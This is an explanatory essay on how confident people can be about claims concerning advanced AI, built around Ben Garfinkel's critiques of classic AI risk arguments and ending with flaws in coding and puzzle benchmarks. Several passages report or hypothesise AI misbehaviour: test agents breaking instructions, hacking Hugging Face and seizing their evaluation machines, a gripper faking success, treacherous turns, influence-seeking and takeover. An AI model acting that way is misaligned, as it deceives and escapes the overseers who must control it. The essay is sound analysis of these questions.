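# How sure should we be about claims concerning advanced AI, and how governance researchers reason from thin evidence

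## What does it mean to be sure of a claim about advanced AI?

"Advanced AI" loosely refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger systems that may follow them. Today's systems write text and program code, answer scientific questions and carry out increasingly long tasks on their own. Governments, companies and charities already act on claims about advanced AI, for example that it can help a novice make a weapon, that it will soon do most office work, or that people could lose control of it. Much of the evidence for these claims is indirect, and some of the claims concern events that have never happened. AI governance researchers, who study how societies should steer the technology, therefore have to decide how much confidence a claim deserves before they can recommend what to do about it.

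Ben Garfinkel drew a helpful distinction in 2020, when he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He now heads the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. He and Anderljung spoke at Virtual EA Global 2020, an online conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Their conversation, *Fireside Chat*, returned to the question of how sure the movement should be about AI, which Garfinkel had raised in a 2018 talk.

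Garfinkel distinguished two ways to be sure. One can be sure that AI would still be a top priority if we knew all the facts and considerations, which he called the robust kind. Or one can be sure only that AI deserves a good deal of effort given how little anyone knows now, which we might call the practical kind. He was talking about a movement's priorities, but the distinction applies to any claim that someone has to act on.

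Garfinkel thought it was very hard to be robustly sure of claims about AI. Nobody knows what future systems will look like, how fast progress will go, or which institutions will matter and when. He compared AI with climate change, where much is also uncertain. Climate scientists do not fully understand the feedback loops, and they may not know whether an extreme outcome has a one in 100 or a one in 1,000 chance of happening. But they do know roughly how hot the world will get and roughly how bad that will be. Garfinkel could find hardly anything that was clear about a world in which AI systems have made human labour mostly unnecessary.

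He illustrated this with a person in the 1500s who hears a rough description of the internet as something that makes it much faster to communicate and find information. That person could reason a little way ahead and guess, say, that businesses would grow larger because they could coordinate over greater distances. But they would be imagining a very fast carrier pigeon, so their picture of the internet would be badly wrong even though the description was true and their guess about businesses might be right.

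For practical purposes, though, Garfinkel felt fairly comfortable. He thought it very likely that AI would eventually transform the world, and he counted around half a dozen "vaguely sketched arguments" for why people might be able to make that go better or worse. Few other subjects offered even that much to someone who cares about the distant future. In an interview that the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2020) released in July of the same year, he also supported the growth of AI safety as a field but said its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny.

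Almost any speculative danger deserves some effort from somebody, so the practical standard may seem too easy to meet. Garfinkel's answer was to limit how much effort he asked for and to be specific about the kind. He wanted at least a few dozen people to think hard about the long-term uses of AI, and perhaps one in five of the effective altruists who worked on the long-term future, though he guessed that the actual share was above half. As he applied it, then, the standard supported a smaller effort than the one he saw around him. He also wanted more of these people to find out what the risk is before they put large resources into particular fixes.

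### Four kinds of claim

Arguments about AI risk tend to mix claims about present capability, future capability, harm and priority. These claims need different evidence, and a person can have good grounds for one but poor grounds for another.

Claims about what AI can do now are the easiest to check, because researchers can set tasks and count the successes. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, AI agents in February 2026 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The claim has to be limited to some programming tasks, because the same systems failed at some simpler things, such as counting the objects in a picture. It also has to be dated, because a year earlier the figure was under ten minutes.

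Predicting future capability from the half-hour result is harder than it looks. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that, in the years up to 2030, progress could slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems began to accelerate AI research. The half-hour result is compatible with all three. Someone who is certain of the measurement has learned that progress was fast until then, but needs evidence about investment, energy supply or the automation of research to expect one path over another.

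Claims about harm from AI depend on people and institutions as well as the technology. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luca Righetti, one of its researchers, of the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also let them draw up a worrying plan of attack, the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Laboratory tests can provide evidence about whether AI helps people make a virus, but not about how many people want to start an epidemic or how often they would fail for other reasons. For those questions, Righetti had to draw on historical cases and expert judgement. The outside experts and forecasters who reviewed his work reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty.

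Some claims are about priority, such as Garfinkel's view that one in five people focused on the long-term future should work on AI. Even if a harm is likely and large, working on it is a poor use of effort if nobody can change it. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, he called it "completely plausible" that this holds for a number of the risks from AI. He asked his hosts to consider what someone in the Near East around 10,000 BC should do after correctly foreseeing that farming will lead to empires and autocratic states. Farming peoples could feed more people on the same land and push others off it, so a band that refused to farm would only have been displaced. Garfinkel suspected that AI systems getting out of control might be different, because a sudden accident seems more preventable. He also thought it reasonable to feel less urgency about a catastrophe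 80 years away than about one ten years away.

Doubt about one claim, like confidence in it, does not automatically carry over to related claims. Garfinkel pointed out that a person who gave a 10% chance to a global AI catastrophe within 20 years might well make it their first concern, even if they cared nothing for the far future. On their own figures, they would be right to work on it even though they think it probably won't happen. They can be more sure that the risk deserves priority than that the harm will occur, just as someone can be sure that fire insurance is worth buying without expecting a fire.

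A current dispute shows how quickly the four kinds of claim merge in practice. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces and presents the Hinton Lectures of 2026, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from an incident at OpenAI. Agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and concludes that the world should probably slow down now. These claims concern the present, the future, harm and priority, in that order. A listener who is certain of the first claim and 80% sure of each later one, given the one before, should be only about 51% sure of all four.

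Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* was written by two sceptics who have long argued with environmentalists about technological catastrophe and who claim no special knowledge of AI. They accept that the agents in the same incident communicated in secret, broke instructions and hacked into outside databases. But they see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and they want to examine how such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe before they believe in one. They also grant that people can do terrible damage with the technology. They disagree with Christiano mostly about the later steps between the agents' behaviour and a catastrophe, so more detail about what the agents did would not by itself persuade them.

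### Chance, ignorance and the half-seen die

Researchers usually state their confidence in a claim as a probability, called a credence. For some claims, nearly everyone should hold the same credence. In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel gave the example of a coin toss, where a reasonable person will say about 50% and someone who says 92% without inside knowledge has made a mistake. He could find no credence that nearly everyone should share for a disaster from advanced AI. His own credence in an existential catastrophe from AI this century varied between low and middle single-digit percentages, and he admitted that his method was too loose for the exact time span to change the number much.

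Part of the difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by looking at similar houses. For advanced AI there are several possible reference classes, and they lead to different estimates. Someone who groups it with the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions will expect enormous and lasting change, much of it beyond anyone's control, while someone who groups it with earlier predictions of technological doom will expect very little. Garfinkel saw the same difficulty in deciding how far evidence should move a person from their starting point. He did not know how much weight to give an analogy with biological evolution, or the fact that the chatbot in the Bing search engine had berated users over whether a film was out yet. He thought that two careful people could end up far apart because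 they weighed such evidence differently.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events and about twenty occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Checking this requires many questions with known outcomes, which exist for elections and quarterly sales but not for AI catastrophes, since none has happened yet. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the Hinton Lectures, describes Christiano as one of the most calibrated people he has ever met. That may be a good reason to listen to him, but his reputation must be based on questions other than whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

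A difference between two sorts of uncertainty underlies these difficulties. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offers a simple model of it in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe.) He imagines that a person has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

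If three faces of a die are visible and one has a star, one in three is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling a star. This assumes that the unseen faces are like the seen ones. If the unseen faces are all blank, the true chance is one in six, and if they all have stars, it is four in six. Lohn builds on this gap to define two further measures, Belief and Plausibility. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, since even a person who knows all six faces cannot say which will come up. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, here about what is on the unseen faces, and turning the die over would remove it.

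A second die has all six faces visible and stars on two of them, so the chance of a star is again one in three. The two dice get the same credence, but only the first has hidden faces, and a look at one of them would change the answer. Garfinkel said that views on AI catastrophe should have very low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily change them in the same way. The dice also make his two kinds of sureness more exact. Being robustly sure means having seen all the faces, while being practically sure means knowing whether to place a bet or whether another face is worth the effort of looking. His advice in 2020 was largely to look.

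Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from chance, and will for some time. Break-ins to computer networks happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, so they can treat much of the uncertainty about them as chance with known odds. Existential risks have no such record. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but that figure describes only the simulated setting, which had two opposing powers and resembled 1958–1962. Experts still don't know how a crisis would develop among today's several powers, or how far leaders would defer to a machine's suggestion.

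### Who has to judge

Much of this judging is done by governance centres such as CSET and GovAI, which study how to govern AI and advise governments and companies. GovAI grew out of research groups at Yale and Oxford that date from 2016 and 2017, took its present name in 2018 and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its readers are officials, company staff and people in civil society who have decisions to make. According to its annual report, they often lack basic information about what AI systems can do today and what effects they have. They also lack a full view of their policy options and the trade-offs, and government bodies in particular lack expert staff.

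These readers cannot wait for the research to finish. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to choose a level of protection without knowing whether the danger was real. In the same period, the European Union drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI, with GovAI's Anderljung as a vice-chair. An adviser who insisted on being robustly sure could have offered no advice in either case. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect certain risks. But early advice can be wrong, and rules based on it can be hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues call this bind, between acting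 too early and waiting too long, the evidence dilemma.

GovAI began as a bet of this sort. In his annual report letter, Garfinkel writes that its founders believed AI was likely to transform the world within decades, a premise he calls "speculative at the time". The most impressive systems then could beat the best human players at Go and some Atari games, but were otherwise more or less toys. Writing at the start of 2026, he thinks the transformation has begun, and points to people without technical training who now build complex software with AI. As GovAI's director, he is hardly a neutral judge of its founding premise, but the systems have clearly changed. That premise was about how far AI would go, however, not about harm. In the same letter, he writes that people still debate whether AI currently makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier.

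## How strong were the arguments that first made AI risk a priority?

In 2018, the Open Philanthropy Project, the leading funder of work on AI risk, directed only about 5% of its grants to that work, and most members of the effective altruism movement who answered surveys did not rank AI first among causes. But career advisers in the movement were recommending the field, and quite a few people had changed careers to enter it or were thinking of doing so. In a London talk that year, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel asked whether the reasons that had first drawn people in were good ones.

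### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel started with what he saw as the intuitive case for working on AI, which has three premises: our actions matter most for their effect on future generations, technology will make the future world very different from ours, and AI is likely to bring especially large changes, even compared with other technologies that could transform the world. Working on AI should therefore be a very good way to influence the future.

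Garfinkel accepted most of this. He agreed that it seems physically possible to build machines that can do everything people do, and that a world with such machines would hardly resemble today's. But he objected that the conclusion does not follow. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything a person could have done early on to make their effects better in a lasting and foreseeable way. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well for people today. Even if the man had known how important industry would become, it isn't clear that he could have done much about it.

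The Englishman lacks leverage over the far future, which even an enormously important technology may not offer. To have leverage in Garfinkel's sense, a person has to find something that is still undecided and will probably last once settled, and be able to tell which outcome is better.

He returned to the problem two years later in his interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He suggested that an altruist during the industrial revolution might have helped inventions spread faster, or supported whichever country seemed best to lead. But England's dominance faded within about two centuries, and the institutions behind it may have been too hard to change. Someone can also be too early to have any influence, like an ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks but could do nothing to shape the electrification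 of the 1800s. His interviewer, Howie Lempel, gave a more hopeful example. In the 1970s, scientists met to agree on ethical codes for genetic engineering well before it had large effects, and some of their norms have lasted. Lempel was unsure how much good this did, since the codes do not cover some experiments that many people now consider dangerous.

After the 2018 talk, an audience member objected that AI differs from steam because it solves problems by itself. Garfinkel thought the best reason to see a difference was that people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but if the handover took a thousand years, nobody alive today could do much to shape it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how it might happen. If people delegated their work to something like 100 billion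 AI employees, they would create a collective system much more powerful than themselves. Eventually they could not reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, would not want it reversed. If that handover is only decades away, people today may have a kind of influence that the Englishman in 1780 did not. The comparison with 1780 therefore depends a good deal on when the handover would happen, which was itself in dispute.

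### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Since the general argument was not enough, Garfinkel looked at three specific ways AI might do lasting damage or good. One was instability. Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and a shift in power between them could make war more likely. New weapons might favour attack over defence or cause accidental escalation. In the interview he also mentioned that underwater drones tracking nuclear submarines could make a country doubt its ability to strike back.

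Garfinkel found many of these worries plausible and badly neglected, but he noted that hardly anyone had researched whether AI is destabilising at all. He also thought that even a war that is mid-sized by historical standards might not have the lasting effects that matter to someone who cares mainly about the far future. By 2020 he also doubted whether working on AI is the best way to prevent war, since hypersonic missiles, American foreign policy or the choice of a president might matter as much over the next couple of decades.

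Lock-in is the idea that an early decision about AI could become permanent. The design of the American constitution and the outcome of the Second World War still shape politics today, so rules for AI, or choices about its design, might last even longer. Garfinkel replied that very few human choices have lasted for many centuries, with the major religions as the main exceptions. It is also hard to know what we should want to fix in place for a very different world. He doubted that anyone would make an irreversible decision about AI soon. He later conceded to Lempel and colleagues that values written into software might be harder to change than older institutions, but he did not know how much this applied to anything people do now.

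The argument that had persuaded the most people was about accidents. Engineers find it hard to build AI systems that behave as intended in all circumstances, and failures could become more serious as the systems gain power and responsibility. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case, an accident that derails civilisation. In the standard scenario, a single system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or any person. Its designers give it a simple goal, which it pursues in a way they did not intend. The usual illustration is a factory owner who tells such a system to maximise paperclip production. The system takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, and nobody can stop it.

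Garfinkel complained that there was very little writing of this kind and even less detailed criticism of it. Most of it also predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and relied on vague concepts such as "optimization power". More specifically, he argued that the story fits badly with how machine learning works. In the story, a system becomes capable before it receives a goal, whereas machine learning developers usually start with a goal or some form of feedback and train the system to become capable of meeting it. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle for a machine because nobody can state them exactly. But developers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks for which nobody can write down exact rules either.

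### Sudden jumps and separate goals

In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel discussed the accident scenario in much more detail. He used Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for the idea that AI will have only modest effects until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly human abilities. He thought it more likely that AI systems would take over more tasks each year and gradually become more general, so that the first system able to do everything a person can do would arrive in a world that already had many powerful AI systems. He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic stories below 10%, but called the number somewhat made up.

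Gradual progress makes the risk easier to handle because small failures come before large ones. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be gripping it. If training tends to produce deception, developers should see many clumsy cases like this before a dangerous one. Writers on AI risk usually reply that a clever system would hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, which they call a treacherous turn. Garfinkel answered that when millions of systems are in use, some will lie badly and get caught, as children do. He accepted that this is less reassuring the more sudden progress is.

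Garfinkel's other main objection was to the assumption that developers will build the intelligence first and choose its goal afterwards. He accepted what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, that one could in principle build a highly intelligent system with almost any goal. He therefore disagreed with critics who say that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be too clever to want paperclips. But the thesis doesn't show that developers will work in that order. He imagined a cleaning robot whose training rewards it only for removing dust. It would throw away dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside, and nobody would want to use it. To build a robot that people do want, developers have to find a better way to convey what they care about. Some AI safety research is therefore a step towards useful products, so safety researchers are less likely to be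 racing against capabilities that advance without their work.

Garfinkel saw that this argument could fail when an AI system's work is hard to judge. It is much harder to tell whether a system has planned a city well than whether it has torn a cushion. Training methods might become good enough to produce a convincing city planner while still leaving it with subtly wrong aims. I. J. Good and Alan Turing had much earlier worried that very capable machines would be hard to control. The city planner is a modern version of that worry that doesn't depend on the paperclip thought experiment.

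Garfinkel also challenged an argument known as instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal, gaining power and resources and avoiding being switched off will usually help to achieve it. Some writers infer that most possible highly capable systems would be dangerous, and that the ones we build probably will be too. Garfinkel pointed out that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, because there is only one way to have them all closed. We still expect to fly with the windows closed, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Predicting whether AI will be dangerous therefore requires considering how developers will select systems, as well as how many possible systems are dangerous.

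Garfinkel expected the most common answer among safety researchers to be a newer idea called mesa-optimisation. A system might learn a goal other than the one that training rewards, just as natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use birth control. The first rigorous paper on the idea was only months old, and Garfinkel said he did not properly understand it. He compared himself to someone who finds gaps in the proof of a theorem that may still be true. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen to roughly a tenth of what it was when *Superintelligence* first convinced him.

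### What ten thousand years of growth can tell us

Economic history offered another reason to expect dramatic change from AI. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy. More people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. If AI could replace people in this loop, the argument goes, the loop might start again and run much faster. Garfinkel examined the historical part of the argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020).

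Suppose the growth rate is g = s × y^B, where y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If B is 1, as in Kremer's hypothesis, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only twice as long as the first. If the supposed trend had continued, growth would have become infinite early in the 21st century.

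Garfinkel found very little support for the trend. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a one-off change explained this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. Most of the older data were extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He concluded that there was less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people had supposed.

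David Roodman, who had just modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, replied in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. The curve reaches infinity in a finite time for any B above 0, though it takes longer when B is smaller. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for world output. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the last, so all the doublings together take a little over three times as long as the first. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range is compatible with both steady exponential growth and considerable acceleration, and he thought the data too poor for the result to count for much anyway.

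Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. He thought that discarding them should mostly return people to their starting view, and he found continuous acceleration a simpler starting view than a series of separate revolutions. Garfinkel gave more weight to how differently foraging, farming and industrial economies work. The dispute matters much less than it might seem, because even if growth has come in separate phases, another, much faster phase could still follow, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes. Christiano summed up the historical evidence for a coming take-off as "maybe, maybe not", and said that losing every point in the argument would not change this. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also calls the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration.

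The stronger argument for explosive growth depends on what AI could do and doesn't need data on ancient growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that an AI workforce could expand quickly, so human labour would no longer limit output. It considers nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but says high confidence is unwarranted. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* concludes, more modestly, that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Garfinkel's essay is compatible with both, because it undercuts a historical trend that would have made the prediction look like simple extrapolation.

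### The replies

Some readers who were worried about AI agreed with much of the 2018 talk and concluded that their field had no good critics. They thought prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng considered the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth answering in detail. The lack of a rebuttal is strong evidence for the arguments only if many qualified people have looked for flaws in them. If few have looked, the arguments may have serious flaws that nobody has found.

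The classic arguments went largely unexamined for a long time. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that people saw how widely the arguments were accepted and assumed somebody must have checked them, perhaps in a private document. Some substantive critiques did exist. He named Katja Grace, Brian Tomasik and the economist Robin Hanson, and was puzzled that so few people seemed to know their work.

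Some of the same readers also argued that the danger did not require a sudden jump. An AI system could improve gradually inside a laboratory and be far ahead of everything outside by the time it got out. This is a fair point against Garfinkel, because the early warnings he relies on come mostly from systems already in wide use.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano dropped the assumption of a sudden jump and said that a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise is probably not how things will go wrong. He described two other possibilities. First, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe as the things they cannot measure get worse. A ministry might, for instance, use AI to raise test scores while children learn less. Second, training can favour influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, which might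 come to dominate a system and then cause sudden breakdowns.

This account fits machine learning much better than the paperclip story does, but it was much less developed. Hanson read it as a familiar problem in economics, in which someone hires an agent, such as a doctor or mechanic, whose interests differ from their own. He objected that research on that problem doesn't show that smarter agents are worse for the people who hire them. Christiano replied, but the exchange went little further. Garfinkel thought that a few blog posts were a poor basis for spending millions of dollars or for asking large numbers of people to change careers. Still, he had more sympathy for these barely written-down arguments than for the detailed ones, which he disagreed with.

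Garfinkel nevertheless thought that AI deserved more people than most other fields. In his 2018 talk, and again in 2020, he held that AI offered a few plausible routes to a better far future, which put it "head and shoulders above" most alternatives. By his count, fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. He did see one advantage in working on nuclear war, which is that its risk has an identifiable minimum. Nuclear war has almost happened before, and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover from one. He could find no such minimum for AI. So in 2020 he thought that someone already drawn to machine learning had good reason to take up safety research, but he would not have urged a biologist leaning towards work on pandemics to switch.

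### When the reasons change but the conclusion stays

Garfinkel ended his talk with a warning about what he called justification drift. If a community stays interested in AI while its reasons for that interest keep changing, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. He compared this drift to a car's "check engine light", which signals that the driver should look under the bonnet but doesn't identify the fault. He thought the movement was especially vulnerable to this problem because AI is fun to talk about and had become part of its culture, sceptical experts seldom engaged in detail, and nobody can check today whether they have improved the distant future.

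When asked for an example, he said he had come to AI because of existential accidents but now cared relatively more about instability. He also knew technical researchers who used to fear a single explosive leap in intelligence and now feared accidents that could happen without one.

One way to tell drift from learning is to check whether people become less confident when they lose a reason. Suppose someone believes there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, for a total of about 14%. If one route turns out to be impossible, the total should fall to just under 10%. If they still say 14%, they need to explain why they now think the other routes are more likely. Garfinkel passes this test because his concern about other dangers from AI rose by less than his fear of accidents fell.

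People who believe in many routes can also give up one without abandoning their conclusion. Christiano says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that dropping almost any single factor he lists would still leave some risk. That is a legitimate position, and refuting the paperclip story does not refute it. But it can also protect a belief from all criticism, since there is always another route to fall back on. Anyone who holds this position should be able to say roughly how much each factor contributes and what they would conclude if several failed.

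A change of argument looks like learning if the new reason follows from something people found out about the technology and would persuade a newcomer who had never heard the old one. The move away from arguments based on sudden jumps in AI capabilities seems to meet this standard fairly well, because it brought the case closer to how machine learning works. It would look worse if people had kept committing money and careers on the basis of the new arguments without anyone examining them, which is what Garfinkel feared in 2020.

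Sceptics can also hold on to a conclusion after their argument for it has weakened. Ng used to compare fear of AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, an argument that depends on the danger being far away. Anyone who relied on it in 2018 and now expects very capable systems soon should either be more worried than before or have a new reason for calm that is sound without the old argument.

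### How the premises have fared by late 2026

The claim that AI stands out among technologies looks much stronger than it did in 2018. The claim that future generations matter most is ethical, so evidence from new models can't confirm or refute it. But the case for working on AI doesn't have to depend on that claim, as Garfinkel showed with his example of a catastrophe within 20 years.

Progress has so far looked more like Garfinkel's gradual expansion than like a brain in a box. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the best score at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, and it has since stayed close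 to 15 points a year. Progress therefore sped up, but no single system moved far ahead of all the others.

This counts against the classic story, though less than it may seem. An average over many tests can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, and a smooth trend up to 2026 does not rule out a jump once AI systems do most of the research on their successors. Gradual progress can also be too fast for institutions to adapt to. Garfinkel himself said in 2020 that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" would have happened.

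The idea that machines cannot grasp what people mean has held up worst. Amateurs now build software with AI by describing what they want in ordinary language and leaving much unsaid, which would not work if the AI took every request as literally as the paperclip machine. But a system can understand an instruction without following it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 went against their instructions, and we need not assume that they misread them. Garfinkel's objection was strong against the scenario in *Superintelligence*, but it is weak against Christiano's worry that training produces systems with aims of their own.

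Garfinkel's expectation that smaller failures would come first has held up too, since that break-in was serious but not catastrophic. His argument also depends on developers learning from such failures in time, which progress in capabilities does not guarantee.

The evidence on leverage is mixed. In 2018, Garfinkel was reluctant to recommend any substantive policy to governments. Since then, companies and legislators have made decisions about AI that could have gone differently. The Englishman of 1780 had no comparable decisions to influence. But the standard in Garfinkel's talk was effects that last and that people can foresee to be good, and a few years of rules and safeguards cannot show that. We also don't yet know whether AI makes a great war more likely, or whether any choice about AI will prove permanent.

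## How much do tests prove about what AI systems can do?

Epoch AI's index is based on test scores, as are most claims about what AI can do. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, which lets researchers compare systems. A claim that AI can reason like a scientist goes much further than a benchmark score, which only shows how one system did on those tasks.

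*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), proposes that anyone assessing a claim about AI ask what exactly is claimed, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. The answers depend heavily on whether the claim concerns something measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. Testers can nearly settle whether a model can serve as a calculator by giving it a few hundred sums, but they can't establish whether it is intelligent that way, however many sums they use.

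Abstract claims need construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A science test has little construct validity if candidates can pass it by using good exam technique. Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether a test covers all the relevant cases (content validity), agrees with an established measure (criterion validity), holds up in other settings (external validity) and takes account of what people will do with the scores (consequential validity).

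They apply these checks to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, because GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It largely fails to support the claim that the model has general reasoning ability at graduate level. That claim might still be true, but the evidence would have to come from other tests, such as logical puzzles, philosophical problems or real graduate exams.

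The ratings are the authors' judgements, and another reader might rate GPQA more favourably. But the method is useful because it makes people state the claim before they argue about the score. However, it assumes that the score is correct, and in 2026 several of the best-known scores turned out to be wrong.

### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real software. The model reads a description of a fault in an open-source program and changes the code, and the repair counts as successful if it passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers screen each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. AI companies then quoted the score whenever they released a leading model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

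OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. For example, one repair failed unless the code contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. Other tests checked for extra features that the description left out.

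That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that repaired everything correctly but knew nothing about the hidden tests might therefore have scored only around 84%, just above the best score at the time. Faults in the test probably explain much of what looked like a limit in the models' ability.

OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. The problems come from public code, which companies use to train their models, and every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes describing a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not mention. Because faulty tests lowered scores while memory raised them, nobody can tell from the total how far the two errors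 cancelled out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 to be (34.1%). A separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable.

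The best models were nevertheless passing 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers were right, only about 66% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an unfinished repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. Some of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is surely real progress, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

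Mathematics tests should be easier to mark, but they also need checking. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version therefore ranked the models fairly well but was a poor measure of how good each one was.

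### One model, two scores

A model takes a test through other software, which testers call a harness. The harness passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, the harness made a very large difference to the score of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must explore each game, work out its aim and reach it in few moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses and reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored up to 99.9%, at lower cost,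 with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

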